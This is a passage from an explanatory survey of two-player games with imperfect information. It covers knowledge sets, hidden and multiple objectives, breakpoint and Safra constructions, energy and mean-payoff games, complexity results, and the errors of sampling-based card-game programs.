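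If the machine can be made to accept, Player 1 wins by keeping track of the machine's whole memory, announcing every symbol correctly and making the right choices. If it can't, Player 1 could win only by announcing a false symbol at some point. But Player 1 doesn't know which cell the opponent is monitoring, so for any false symbol it announces, there is a play in which the opponent chose the cell it misreports. Player 1 therefore has a sure win exactly when the machine can be made to accept.

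For a machine with 50 cells that each hold 0 or 1, the game needs about 5,000 states for every internal state of the machine ($50 \times 50 \times 2$). An honest player's knowledge set contains 50 of these states, one for each cell the opponent might be monitoring, and together they record the contents of the entire memory. There are $2^{50}$ possible memory contents, so the player may need that many knowledge sets, even though the game's graph fits easily on a computer.

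The construction relies on the machine being able to run for a very long time. Some games, such as the box game with one guess and no listening, cannot return to an earlier state until they are over. Chatterjee and Doyen show that the problem is only PSPACE-complete for these games. Every line of play is short, so an algorithm can explore the knowledge game one line at a time and reuse its memory for the next.

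The added complexity of partial sight also depends on how the problem is written down. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a claim by Kupferman and Vardi that imperfect information adds no complexity when the input is a specification in certain temporal logics, because synthesis from such formulas is already complete for EXPTIME or doubly exponential time under perfect information. A short formula can describe an enormous game, and the work of unfolding it hides the extra work that partial sight causes. That extra work becomes visible when the input is the full game graph.

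## What changes when a player cannot see whether it is winning?

The knowledge game can give the wrong winner when the objective is hidden, which is why Chatterjee and colleagues restricted their construction to visible objectives. Two small games show how this error arises.

In both games, the player has to visit the state $p$ infinitely often, but all states look alike to it. It has only one move, so the opponent makes every real choice. In the first round, the opponent moves from the start to either $p$ or $q$. The play then alternates between $p$ and $q$ in game A, and stays in the chosen state forever in game B.

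The player wins game A because every play visits $p$ every other round, but it has no sure win in game B because the opponent can go to $q$ and stay there. In both games, the knowledge set is $\{p, q\}$ from the first round on. The two knowledge games are identical, so no rule that determines the winner from the knowledge game alone can be right about both.

A knowledge set lists the states the game could be in now, but not which earlier state each could have come from. In game B, $p$ always comes from $p$ and $q$ from $q$, while in game A, $p$ comes from $q$ and $q$ from $p$. This difference has no effect when the objective is visible, but it can determine who wins when the objective is hidden.

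### Keeping track of overdue visits

For a Büchi objective with target states $T$, one more set is enough. Alongside its knowledge set $K$, the player keeps an overdue set $D$, which contains the states the game could be in without having visited the target since the last reset. At the start, $D$ is $\{l_0\}$ without any target state. After the move $\sigma$ and the observation $o$, the player updates its knowledge set to $K'$ as before, and its overdue set to

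$$D' = \begin{cases} (\mathrm{Post}_\sigma(D) \cap \gamma(o)) \setminus T & \text{if } D \neq \emptyset, \\ K' \setminus T & \text{if } D = \emptyset. \end{cases}$$

The first case carries the overdue states forward and drops any that have just reached the target. Once none is left, the second case makes every possible state outside the target overdue again. The player wins if $D$ is empty infinitely often. This new condition is visible because the player can work out $D$ from its own record. Miyano and Hayashi introduced this method, called the breakpoint construction, for automata in 1984.

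| Round | Knowledge set, both games | Overdue set in A | Overdue set in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {*start*} | {*start*} | {*start*} |
| 1 | {p, q} | {q} | {q} |
| 2 | {p, q} | empty | {q} |
| 3 | {p, q} | {q} | {q} |
| 4 | {p, q} | empty | {q} |

In game A the overdue set is empty every second round. In game B it never is.

To see that the test is correct in general, suppose first that $D$ is empty infinitely often. Every play that fits the record has visited the target between each reset and the next, so all these plays are wins. Now suppose that $D$ is never empty after some round. The overdue states of the later rounds, with arrows from each state to its possible successors, form an infinite graph. By König's lemma, this graph contains an infinite path. That path belongs to a play that fits everything the player has seen and never visits the target again.

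The pairs $(K, D)$ are the positions of a new game with perfect information. Each of the $n$ original states is outside $K$, in $K$ only, or in both $K$ and $D$, so there are at most $3^n$ pairs. For ten states, that is at most 59,049 pairs, compared with 1,023 knowledge sets.

The player also has to remember the overdue set while it plays. Suppose the opponent permanently places a prize in box A or box B. The player repeatedly opens a box and must open the right one infinitely often, but it never learns what was inside. After each guess, the game passes through a state that marks the guess as right or wrong, which the player cannot tell apart, and then returns to $A$ or $B$. The knowledge set before every guess is $\{A, B\}$, so a player that remembers nothing else will open the same box every time and may always be wrong. A player that also remembers the overdue set opens box A, which leaves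 only $B$ overdue, then opens box B, which empties the set, and then starts again. So the rule that the knowledge set is all the memory a player needs holds only for visible objectives.

### Faults that have to stop

A co-Büchi objective requires that something bad happen only finitely often, and the overdue set is not enough for this. For example, suppose a machine that the player cannot see starts out running, and in each round it either keeps running or has a fault. In one version, a machine with a fault retires for good. In the other, it may also go back to running. The player wins if the faults eventually stop. It wins the first version, where no play has more than one fault, but has no sure win in the second, where the machine can break down repeatedly. In both versions, the knowledge set from the second round on is {*running*, *fault*, *retired*}, and a fault could have happened in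 any round, so the knowledge sets don't determine whether a single play can have infinitely many faults.

A losing play in a Büchi game eventually stops visiting the target for good, whereas a losing play in the machine game keeps alternating between faults and fault-free stretches of any length.

The player could instead track an inner set of the states that a play could have reached with at least one fault since the last reset. A reset happens when the inner set equals the knowledge set, and the player then empties the inner set. If resets happen infinitely often, some play has infinitely many faults. This is because each state at a reset ends a path that starts from a state at the previous reset and contains a fault, and König's lemma joins such paths into one play. In the machine that can return to running, a reset happens every other round. In the machine that retires, a reset never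 happens, because at every round the machine could have been running the whole time.

But a game can produce no resets even if one of its plays has infinitely many faults. Suppose the opponent secretly chooses at the start between the machine that can return to running and a sound one that never fails. The state *sound* never enters the inner set, so there is never a reset, even though the other machine can break down infinitely often.

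Safra's construction, published in 1988, solves this by making the same comparison inside smaller sets. It keeps a tree of sets with the knowledge set at the root. States where a fault has just happened start a new set below the one that contains them, and each round the construction replaces the states in every set with their successors. If two sets at the same level share a state, it stays only in the older set. When the sets directly below another set cover it, the construction deletes them and marks the set they covered. A losing play exists exactly when some set survives forever and receives infinitely many marks. In the example, the set that begins with the first fault soon contains all three states of the unreliable machine and then gets a mark every other round.

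Every set in the tree contains at least one state that no set below it contains, so the tree has at most $n$ sets. The number of possible trees is $2^{O(n \log n)}$, which grows faster than $3^n$. Michel proved in 1988 that complementing a Büchi automaton can require on the order of $n!$ states, so no construction as small as the breakpoint construction can work.

Parity objectives lead to the same problem. In a losing play, the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. An automaton can guess this number and the round after which no smaller one appears, then check that the guessed number occurs infinitely often. That check is a Büchi condition, so Safra's construction applies. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) states the general theorem that deterministic parity automata recognise the same sets of infinite sequences as nondeterministic Büchi automata.

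Solving games with hidden objectives is at least as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic Büchi automaton is universal, meaning that it accepts every infinite word. Such an automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs on that word visits accepting states infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues note that deciding universality reduces to a game with a hidden objective. The automaton's states become the states of the game, and its letters become Player 1's moves. Player 2 picks the transitions. Player 1 sees nothing and must ensure that the play visits accepting states only finitely often, so a pure strategy for Player 1 is an infinite word chosen in advance. The strategy is sure winning if the automaton has no accepting run on that word, so Player 1 has a sure win exactly when the automaton is not universal.

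### Turning a hidden objective into a visible one

Chatterjee and Doyen give a general method that converts any hidden parity objective into a visible one. It has three steps.

1. Build an automaton that reads the player's observations and moves and guesses the hidden states. Its states are those of the game. When it is in $\ell$ and reads $(o, \sigma)$, it checks that $\ell$ produces $o$ and goes to any state that a $\sigma$-transition can reach. Each priority goes up by one, which swaps odd and even. The automaton therefore accepts a sequence if at least one losing play produces it.
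2. Construct a deterministic parity automaton $M$ that accepts all the other sequences. In general this takes a construction like Safra's. For a Büchi objective, the breakpoint construction is enough.
3. Run $M$ alongside the game. A state of the new game is a pair $(\ell, u)$, where $u$ is the current state of $M$. The player sees $u$ and the observation of $\ell$, and the priority of the pair depends only on $u$.

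The automaton in the first step can have more than one run on a sequence, although Chatterjee and Doyen remark that it has at most one. In game B, it has two runs on the player's only possible record, one that stays in $p$ and one that stays in $q$. Their result doesn't depend on the remark, since the second step can handle any number of runs.

Seeing $u$ gives the player no new information, because $M$ is deterministic and reads only what is already in the player's record. But the objective becomes stricter, because a play wins the new game only if every play with the same record wins the original. This makes no difference to sure winning. If an observation-based strategy allows a play, the opponent can also produce any other play with the same record, so a sure-winning strategy has to win all of them anyway. The stricter objective can make a difference when the player only has to win with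 probability 1, because the losing plays among those with the same record might together have probability zero.

Deciding whether the player has a sure win is EXPTIME-complete for hidden parity objectives, as it is for visible ones, even though $M$ can be exponentially larger than the game. Because the player sees $u$, each knowledge set in the product consists of one $u$ and a set of original states, so there are at most $2^n \cdot |M|$ of them. Both $2^n$ and $|M|$ are single exponentials, so $2^n \cdot |M|$ is too, and the subset construction does not add a second exponential. For a Büchi game with ten states, $M$ has up to 59,049 states and the product up to 590,490. The number of subsets of the product then has more than 177,000 digits, but at most about 60 million of these subsets can be knowledge sets.

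Reachability and safety objectives need no automaton, because the result is fixed once a play reaches the target or leaves the safe states. Chatterjee and Doyen make the target or unsafe states absorbing, so the game never leaves them, and visible to the player. For the robot looking for a room with no bell to signal its arrival, this means ending the game in that room and installing a bell. The bell doesn't help the robot win. While it is silent, the robot knows it hasn't arrived, but a robot without a bell can act on that assumption anyway. If it has already arrived, it has won and its moves no longer matter.

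This shortcut fails for Büchi objectives because the game continues after each visit to the target, so the player could learn from a bell where it is and use that information later.

### Running scores the player cannot see

Some objectives concern a quantity, such as the fuel in a tank or the average profit per day. Each transition then has a whole-number weight, which may be negative. In an energy game, the player starts with a credit $c_0$, and the credit plus the sum of the weights so far must never fall below zero. In a mean-payoff game, the long-run average weight must reach a given threshold. With perfect information, each kind of game translates into the other, and an algorithm can decide who wins.

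*Energy and Mean-Payoff Games with Imperfect Information* (Degorre, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) studies these games with hidden weights, where two transitions can look the same to the player but have different weights. Each possible state then has its own running score, and the scores can drift apart without limit, so the finite sets and trees used for parity objectives cannot record them.

If the credit is given, an algorithm still exists. For each possible state $q$, the player tracks the lowest energy level $f(q)$ with which the game could have arrived there. It can ignore higher levels, since a strategy that keeps the lowest one from going negative protects the others too. After the move $\sigma$, the new levels are

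$$f'(q) = \min_{q'} \big( f(q') + w(q', \sigma, q) \big),$$

where $q'$ ranges over the previous possible states with a $\sigma$-transition to $q$, and $w$ is its weight. The algorithm explores every line of play and stops in two cases. If some level is negative, the player has lost that line. If the possible states are the same as at an earlier point and no level is lower than it was then, the player is safe, because it can repeat what it did from the earlier point for as long as it likes. Dickson's lemma ensures that every line stops. It implies that any infinite sequence of lists of $n$ natural numbers contains a list that is at least as large, entry by entry, as some earlier one.

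The search can be extraordinarily long. In *The Fixed Initial Credit Problem for Partial-Observation Energy Games is Ack-complete*, Pérez (2015) measures its length with a family of functions that starts with $F_0(x) = x + 1$. Each $F_{i+1}(x)$ applies $F_i$ to $x$ a total of $x + 1$ times, and $F_\omega(x) = F_x(x)$ is a version of the Ackermann function. This function gives $F_\omega(1) = 3$ and $F_\omega(2) = 23$, but $F_\omega(3)$ is greater than $2^{2^{2^{70}}}$. Pérez proved that the energy problem can be solved in time of this order and is as hard as any problem solvable in that time.

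No algorithm can decide whether some starting credit would be enough, even for players who see nothing. Degorre and colleagues prove this with two-counter machines, simple programs that can raise either of two counters by one, lower it by one and test it for zero. It is undecidable whether such a program halts. In the game, Player 1 has to write out a complete halting run of the program, over and over, while Player 2 secretly chooses one rule to check.

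One of these rules is that a counter must be zero whenever Player 1 says it is. To check this, the game lowers the energy by one each time the counter goes up and raises it by one each time the counter goes down. The changes cancel if the counter is back at zero, but after a false claim the energy has dropped by the counter's value, which is at least one. If the program halts, Player 1 can repeat its correct run forever, with enough credit to cover the temporary dips. If the program never halts, every attempt contains a mistake or never ends, and either way Player 2 has a check that eventually uses up any credit.

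An algorithm can confirm a "yes" by trying the credits 0, 1, 2 and so on until one works, but it has no general way to confirm that none will.

### Averages that depend on when one looks

In a mean-payoff game, the running average may never converge, so the payoff can be defined as either its limit superior or its limit inferior. The limit superior is the highest value that the running average keeps returning to or approaching, and the limit inferior is the lowest. With perfect information, the same player wins under either definition.

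An example from Degorre and colleagues, retold with boxes, shows that this changes when the weights are hidden. The opponent puts a prize in box A or box B and never moves it. In each round the player opens one box, and its payoff is −1 if the box is wrong and 0 if it is right, but the player never sees the payoff. Suppose the player opens box A many times in a row, then box B many more times, then box A again, and so on, so that the $i$-th block is $i$ times as long as everything before it. At the end of a block spent on the right box, at most $1/(i+1)$ of all rounds so far were spent on the wrong one. The limit superior of the player's average payoff is therefore 0, wherever the prize is.

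The player can't guarantee a limit inferior above $-\tfrac12$. After any round, there is at least one box that the player has opened no more than half the time. For one of the two boxes, this is true after infinitely many rounds, and if the prize is there, the average is $-\tfrac12$ or less infinitely often. A player with finite memory eventually repeats a fixed pattern of moves in this game, so it can't guarantee more than $-\tfrac12$ for either limit. Guaranteeing 0 for the limit superior therefore requires infinite memory.

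Degorre and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could decide if the player can keep the limit inferior at 0 or above. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (Hunter, Pauly and colleagues, 2018) proved that no algorithm can, and that the player may need infinite memory here too. Its example works like a maintenance schedule. The player loses 1 at each inspection, but the opponent may plant a hidden fault during an inspection, and the player then loses 1 in every round until the next one. After that next inspection, the player gains 1 per round forever. The player must never stop inspecting, but inspecting at fixed intervals leads to a fixed average loss. It can win by waiting one round between inspections, then two, then three, and so on, so that the average loss tends to 0.

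| What the player must guarantee, with hidden weights | Can an algorithm decide whether it can? |
|---|---|
| Energy never below zero, credit given | yes, but in Ackermannian time |
| Energy never below zero, for some credit | no, even if the player sees nothing |
| Average above 0, under either definition | no, even if the player sees nothing |
| Limit superior at least 0 | no |
| Limit inferior at least 0 | no |
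| Average at least 0, using finite memory | no, even if the player sees nothing |

### Restrictions that bring an algorithm back

The simplest restriction is to make the weights visible, for example by giving a vehicle a fuel gauge. All plays with the same record then have the same running score, so each move in the knowledge game has a definite weight. Degorre and colleagues show that the mean-payoff problem and both energy problems become EXPTIME-complete.

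Hunter and colleagues keep the weights hidden and restrict how the scores can change over a cycle. With perfect information, players can stop a mean-payoff game the first time it returns to an earlier state and let the average weight on that cycle decide the winner. Under partial sight, a cycle instead returns to an earlier knowledge set. It is good for the player if no possible state has a lower score than at the start of the cycle, and bad if all of them do (the opponent may first rule some states out). Many cycles are neither good nor bad. For example, in the game where opening a wrong box lowers the score by 1, opening box A leads from $\{A, B\}$ back to $\{A, B\}$, with the score unchanged for $A$ and 1 lower for $B$.

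If every cycle that can close first is good or bad, finding the winner is EXPTIME-complete, and a strategy with exponential memory is enough to win. Hunter and colleagues also consider a looser condition, that one player can force a good or a bad cycle at some point. An algorithm can still find the winner under this condition, but the problem is at least as hard as any other decidable problem, and no algorithm can decide whether a given game meets the condition.

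Similar limits apply in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where a single player chooses moves and chance, rather than an opponent, picks the next state. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) again uses two-counter machines to prove undecidability results for total and long-run average reward. It proves them first for POMDPs in which all states look alike, then extends them to partially observable games.

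Occasionally revealing the state to a player can make it possible to approximate how well that player can do. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, study players who never see their rewards and want the highest long-run average. In general, no algorithm can approximate the best achievable value. They add the condition that each new state has some positive probability of being revealed to the player as the game enters it. An exponential-time algorithm can then approximate the value as closely as desired. The problem remains EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed error just below one half, when rewards range from 0 to 1.

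## What if the opponent secretly fixes which win condition counts?

An inspector secretly picks one room of an office building before a cleaning robot starts work, and the robot passes if it has cleaned that room by morning. The robot sees everything that happens overnight, but none of it depends on the inspector's choice, so the robot can be sure of passing only if it cleans every room.

These games have several possible goals $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_k$. The opponent secretly fixes one of them, and every later move is public. The conversion with copies of the graph turns such a game into one with a hidden objective. The player does not need the automata that hidden objectives usually require, because the inspector example already gives the full solution.

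### One strategy for every goal

Assume that the states, moves and observations are the same whichever goal is in force, and that the player always sees the current state. Then

$$\alpha \text{ is sure winning} \iff \text{every play consistent with } \alpha \text{ lies in } \varphi_1 \cap \cdots \cap \varphi_k.$$

A play that satisfies all the goals satisfies the one in force, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose $\alpha$ allows a play $\pi$ that violates $\varphi_i$. The opponent could have fixed $\varphi_i$ at the start and then made the same moves as in $\pi$. Because the player's strategy is observation-based, the player would have seen the same record and made the same moves. The resulting play would again be $\pi$, which the player loses because it violates $\varphi_i$, the goal in force.

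In the graph with copies, the player's knowledge set at state $\ell$ is always $\{(\ell,1), \ldots, (\ell,k)\}$, so the player can never rule out any of the $k$ goals. The opponent's moves may hint at which goal is in force, but a sure win cannot rely on such hints, because the opponent could make the same moves under any other goal.

The equivalence fails if the rules of play reveal which win condition counts. In the box game with listening, the rattle depends on where the prize is, so the player only has to satisfy the goals that are consistent with what it heard.

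If nothing reveals which goal counts, the player faces an ordinary game with perfect information whose objective is the conjunction of all the goals. The player then needs one strategy that wins for every goal ($\exists \alpha\, \forall i$), whereas a player who knows the goal can use a different winning strategy for each ($\forall i\, \exists \alpha$). For example, at a fork with no way back, where $\varphi_1$ requires going left and $\varphi_2$ requires going right, the player can achieve either goal but not both.

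As in the one-guess box game, the opponent has no sure win at the fork either.

### What several goals cost

Several safety objectives combine into one. A play stays inside both $T_1$ and $T_2$ exactly when it stays inside $T_1 \cap T_2$, so an algorithm can intersect the safe sets and solve a single safety game in linear time. Co-Büchi objectives combine in the same way, because a play that eventually stays in each of several sets eventually stays in all of them.

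With Büchi objectives, a play can visit different targets at different times, so requiring it to visit their intersection would be too strict. The player can instead aim for the targets in rotation, from $T_1$ through $T_k$ and then back to $T_1$. A counter with $k$ values tracks the next target, which makes the graph only $k$ times larger. The player can safely ignore a visit to $T_2$ while waiting for $T_1$, since a winning play has to return to $T_2$ anyway.

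With reachability objectives, the player may get only one chance to visit a target, so it has to visit targets in whatever order the opponent allows and remember which ones it has visited. In *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games*, Fijalkow and Horn (2010) add the set of visited targets to the state and solve an ordinary reachability game on the result. For $k$ targets, this takes time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the graph. Five targets require 32 copies of the graph, and 50 require about a million billion. Fijalkow and Horn prove that deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete when the number of targets can grow with the graph.

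One example in the paper shows how much the player may have to remember. The opponent repeatedly names one of $k$ colours. Each time, the player can either collect that colour and continue, or collect every other colour and stop. The player wins by collecting each colour the first time the opponent names it, and stopping the first time the opponent repeats one. The player must therefore remember exactly which colours it has, and there are $2^k - 1$ possible sets before it has them all. With five colours, it needs 31 memory states, and no winning strategy uses fewer.

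The size of the target sets also matters. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists if every target is a single state. For any two targets, the player must be able to force a visit from at least one of them to the other. Otherwise, once the player reaches either one, the opponent can keep the player away from the other forever. If the player can do this for every pair, and can force a visit to each target from the start, it can visit all the targets in one fixed order.

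The problem is PSPACE-complete with three states per target, and its complexity with two is open. One way to make progress would be to show that the opponent never needs more than some fixed number of memory states, which would put the problem in a class inside PSPACE. Both papers called a bound of four memory states plausible. Neider (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets*, found games with five and six targets in which the opponent needs five and six memory states, respectively. Four are therefore not always enough, but a larger fixed number might be.

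A player who can't cover every goal can still cover some of them. Bose and colleagues distinguish the number of targets a player can be sure to visit from the number it can name in advance and then be sure to visit. In their example with five targets, the player can be sure to visit two, but the opponent influences which two, so the player can name only one in advance. When the opponent secretly fixes the goal, only the targets named in advance form a set of goals for which the player surely wins. If each target is a single state, finding the largest number of targets the player can name takes polynomial time, while finding the largest number it can be sure to visit is coNP-hard (coNP is the counterpart of NP for "no" answers).

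### Two parity goals

With perfect information, deciding the winner of a game with a single parity goal is in P. But *Generalized Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2007) proves that the problem is coNP-complete for a conjunction of parity goals, even if there are only two.

The proof uses the satisfiability problem. A formula consists of clauses, each a list of literals joined by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true. In the game, the player names a clause in each round, and the opponent answers with a literal from it.

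The priorities here are converted to the rule that the smallest priority seen infinitely often must be even. Under $\varphi_1$, the literal $x_i$ has priority $2i+1$ and $\lnot x_i$ has priority $2i$. $\varphi_2$ swaps these two priorities. All other states have a priority too large to matter. The outcome depends on the lowest-numbered variable $x_i$ that the opponent uses infinitely often. If the opponent uses both $x_i$ and $\lnot x_i$ infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is $2i$ under both goals, so the player meets both. If it uses only one of them infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is $2i+1$ under one of the goals, so the player fails that goal.

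If the formula is satisfiable, the opponent can pick a satisfying assignment and always answer with a literal that is true under it. The opponent then never uses both a variable and its negation, so one goal fails.

Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. An opponent who only has to make one of several parity goals fail needs no memory, as *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) restates, so we only need to consider opponents who always answer a given clause with the same literal. If those answers never contradicted one another, they would give a satisfying assignment. The opponent must therefore answer one clause with $x_i$ and another with $\lnot x_i$, and the player beats this opponent by alternating between the two clauses. So the opponent has no winning strategy, and in a game with perfect information and parity goals, this means the player has one. The player has a sure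 win exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The hardness depends on the number of priorities growing with the formula. If the number of goals and the number of priorities are both fixed, the problem is in P.

| Objective | One known goal, everything visible | Several possible goals, moves public | One known goal, states hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | P | P | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability | P | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
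| Büchi or co-Büchi | P | P | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | P | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The problem with several reachability goals is in a higher complexity class than the problem with several parity goals, even though parity objectives can express reachability. This is because expressing $k$ reachability goals as parity goals requires the graph to record which targets the play has visited. That can make the graph $2^k$ times larger, so the coNP bound for parity goals doesn't carry over.

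### A secretly chosen clause

A reduction from quantified Boolean formulas shows that reachability is PSPACE-hard. In these formulas, every variable has a quantifier, "for some" ($\exists$) or "for all" ($\forall$). Such a formula can be read as a game in which the player and the opponent assign values to the variables from left to right. The player chooses values for the $\exists$ variables and the opponent for the $\forall$ variables. The formula is true if the player can make every clause true whatever the opponent chooses. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

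Fijalkow and Horn draw this game as a row of forks, one for each variable, with a branch for "true" and a branch for "false". Each clause becomes a target set containing the branches that make it true. A play visits every target set exactly when the chosen values satisfy every clause. Clauses with three literals give targets with three states, so three states per target are enough for hardness.

In Chatterjee and Doyen's version, the opponent secretly picks one clause at the start, and only that clause counts. The player sees the values of the variables but not the chosen clause. The player wins as soon as a literal in that clause is true, and loses if every variable has a value and no literal in the clause is true. Since any clause might be the chosen one, the player can be sure of winning only if it can make every clause true, which means that the formula is true. By the equivalence above,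 the two constructions are the same game, and the list of targets in one corresponds to the secret in the other. The secret-clause game never returns to an earlier state before it ends, so it also proves the hardness half of the PSPACE-completeness result for games with that property.

The construction as published needs a small repair. Its states record the monitored clause and the next variable, but not the value the opponent has just chosen. If the monitored clause doesn't mention a $\forall$ variable $y$, the player is therefore shown "$y$ is true" whatever the opponent chose, and this can reveal the clause. Take

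$$\forall y\, \exists z\; (y \lor z) \land (\lnot z).$$

This formula is false, because when $y$ is false, the first clause holds only if $z$ is true and the second only if $z$ is false. Yet the player wins the published game. While the game is still undecided, the player sees "$y$ is false" only when the opponent monitors the first clause, and "$y$ is true" only when the opponent monitors the second, so the player always knows how to set $z$. Adding the latest value to the state fixes the problem and at most doubles the number of states.

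A smaller formula shows what the secret costs the player:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y).$$

The player sets $x$, then the opponent sees it and sets $y$. Both clauses are true only if $x$ and $y$ differ.

| Monitored clause | Player makes $x$ true | Player makes $x$ false |
|---|---|---|
| $x \lor y$ | wins | loses if $y$ is false |
| $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$ | loses if $y$ is true | wins |

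A player who knows which clause counts can choose the winning entry in that clause's row. Without that knowledge, the player has to choose a column, and every column contains a possible loss, so no choice guarantees a win. The player could still guarantee a win without knowing the clause if the opponent had to set $y$ first, because giving $x$ the opposite value would satisfy both clauses.

### The error of solving each world separately

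Many programs for card games handle hidden information by sampling. They guess a possible "world", such as a deal of the unseen cards, and solve it as if all the cards were face up. After doing this for many worlds, they play the move that does best on average. The formula above has two worlds, one for each clause. This method finds a sure win in both, so it rates the position as a certain win even though the player has no sure win.

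Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, argued that such methods must play suboptimally, and traced this to two distinct problems. The error in the clause game is the one they called strategy fusion. The program combines a strategy that makes $x$ true in one world with a strategy that makes it false in the other, as if the player could tell the worlds apart. The combined strategy is not observation-based. Sampling more worlds does not help, and in this example the program has already examined every world there is. (Their other problem, non-locality, arises because the method ignores what an informed opponent's earlier moves reveal.)

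An overestimate leads to a bad move only when one part of the game requires different moves in different worlds and another part offers something reliably better, as Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*. Suppose the player can choose between playing the clause game and taking a guaranteed win. The program rates both as certain wins, so it may choose the clause game. If the alternative were a guaranteed loss, the program would correctly choose the clause game, though it would still overrate its chances there.

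Experiments with sampling have had mixed results. Frank and Basin (2001), in *A theoretical and empirical investigation of search in imperfect information games*, found that even in very simple game trees, the chance of sampling finding an optimal strategy quickly approaches zero as the tree grows. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, found that sampling solved 66% of problems from a bridge textbook, while a method they designed to reduce these errors solved over 95%.

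However, the bridge program GIB relied mainly on sampling and reached roughly the level of human experts by 2001. Long and colleagues measured the effect of the errors in the card game Skat, using 3,000 games that were still undecided with three tricks left. Sampling lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a near-optimal solution. Only about 15% of games are undecided at that stage, so the loss over a series of 180 deals is about 11 points, far below the standard deviation of 778.

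They also compared sampling with optimal play on artificial game trees. Sampling did worst when players could often still change the result with the last move. They suggest this is probably because the program then always treats the important decisions as coming later, when it assumes it will have identified the world it is in. In a trick-taking game, the program often does have more information by then, because every card played reveals something about the deal. But play reveals nothing about a secret goal that has no effect on it.

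### When the initial secret is all that is hidden

Li and colleagues call their games with public moves combinatorial games with incomplete information. Each has four parts:

- a finite set of worlds, with a probability for each
- for each player, a rule for which worlds look alike to that player
- a public tree of moves, which is the same in every world
- a reward for each player that depends on the final position and the world.

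After chance draws the world, the players move down the tree, and a pure strategy must pick the same move in worlds that look alike to the player. The clause game fits this pattern if each clause is a world and only the opponent can tell the worlds apart.

The definition also allows some randomness during play. For example, if a game has a fixed number of dice rolls at fixed times, chance can draw all the results at the start as part of the world.

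Li and colleagues ask whether one side, MAX, has a pure strategy that guarantees an average reward of at least a given threshold, whatever the opposing side, MIN, does. The answer depends on what each side knows about the world. Either side may also be a team whose members see different things.

| | MIN knows the world | MIN knows part of it | MIN is a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX knows the world | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
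| MAX knows part of it | NP-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| MAX is a team | NP-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems of deciding whether some choice passes a quick test against every possible reply. It includes both NP and coNP.

Perhaps the most surprising entry is the case where MAX knows the world and MIN knows only part of it, because the better-informed side faces the hard problem. Li and colleagues prove this with vertex covers. A vertex cover of a network is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a network has a cover of a given size is NP-complete. In their game, chance picks an edge uniformly at random, and only MAX sees it. MAX publicly names a point, and MIN then guesses the edge. MAX receives 1 if its point is an end of the edge and MIN's guess is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

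MAX's best pure strategies assign each edge to one of its ends. Since the strategy has to do well against every reply, MIN may as well know it. When MAX names a point, MIN can guess one of the edges assigned to that point, and it will be right for exactly one edge per point that MAX uses. If MAX uses $k$ points to cover $|E|$ edges, its average reward is therefore

$$1 - \frac{k}{|E|}.$$

MAX should use as few points as possible, so finding its best strategy means finding the smallest vertex cover. In a triangle, the smallest cover has two points, and MAX can guarantee only $1/3$. In a star with five edges, MAX can cover every edge by always naming the centre, which reveals nothing, and it can guarantee $4/5$.

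For a single player, the problem is harder when the goal is a high average across worlds instead of a sure win. To find out whether MAX has a sure win, an algorithm can mark a final position as good if it is a win in every world that MAX can't tell apart, then work backwards through the tree as in chess. This is the conjunction of goals again, and it takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. When the goal is an average, MAX must also choose which worlds to give up. Frank and Basin proved that this problem is NP-complete when the player tries to win in as many worlds as possible against an opponent who knows the world.

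This is consistent with the PSPACE-hardness of the clause game because the two results measure size differently. A row of 50 forks is a small graph, but its game tree has $2^{50}$ final positions. For this reason, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, treat games written out as trees and games given by compact rules as separate problems. Real card games have compact rules, but their trees are far too large to write out. Long and colleagues count about $6.35 \times 10^{11}$ possible hands for a single bridge player.

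Every entry in the table is the same for general game trees, so Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of playing games to incomplete information alone. Their result supports this for the worst case on finite trees, but it doesn't show that typical games are hard, and the Skat results suggest that many are not. The result also depends on which strategies MAX may use. If MAX may randomise, the three NP-complete entries in which neither side is a team drop to P.

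The conclusion also does not extend to games on graphs that can go on forever. In these games, a player with several possible safety goals can find a sure win in linear time if all moves are public, but deciding whether a player can surely win with a single known safety goal is EXPTIME-complete if states are hidden. When the opponent only fixes a secret at the start, the player faces the same $k$ possibilities throughout, but an opponent who keeps making hidden moves can create new uncertainty each time, and the player may have to distinguish exponentially many knowledge sets.

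## When does choosing at random help, and when can no algorithm decide?

If a prize stays in one of two boxes, a player who opens both in turn is sure to find it. If an opponent may move the prize before every guess, the player has no sure win, because a fixed plan has the player open one particular box each round, and the prize may be in the other box every time. As in the one-guess game, the opponent has no sure win either. The game therefore lacks determinacy, the property that one of the players always has a sure win, which holds for games with perfect information and a standard objective.

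The player can still win with a coin. If it tosses a fair coin before each guess, it is right with probability one half wherever the prize is, since the opponent has to hide the prize before the coin lands. The chance of $n$ misses in a row is

$$2^{-n},$$

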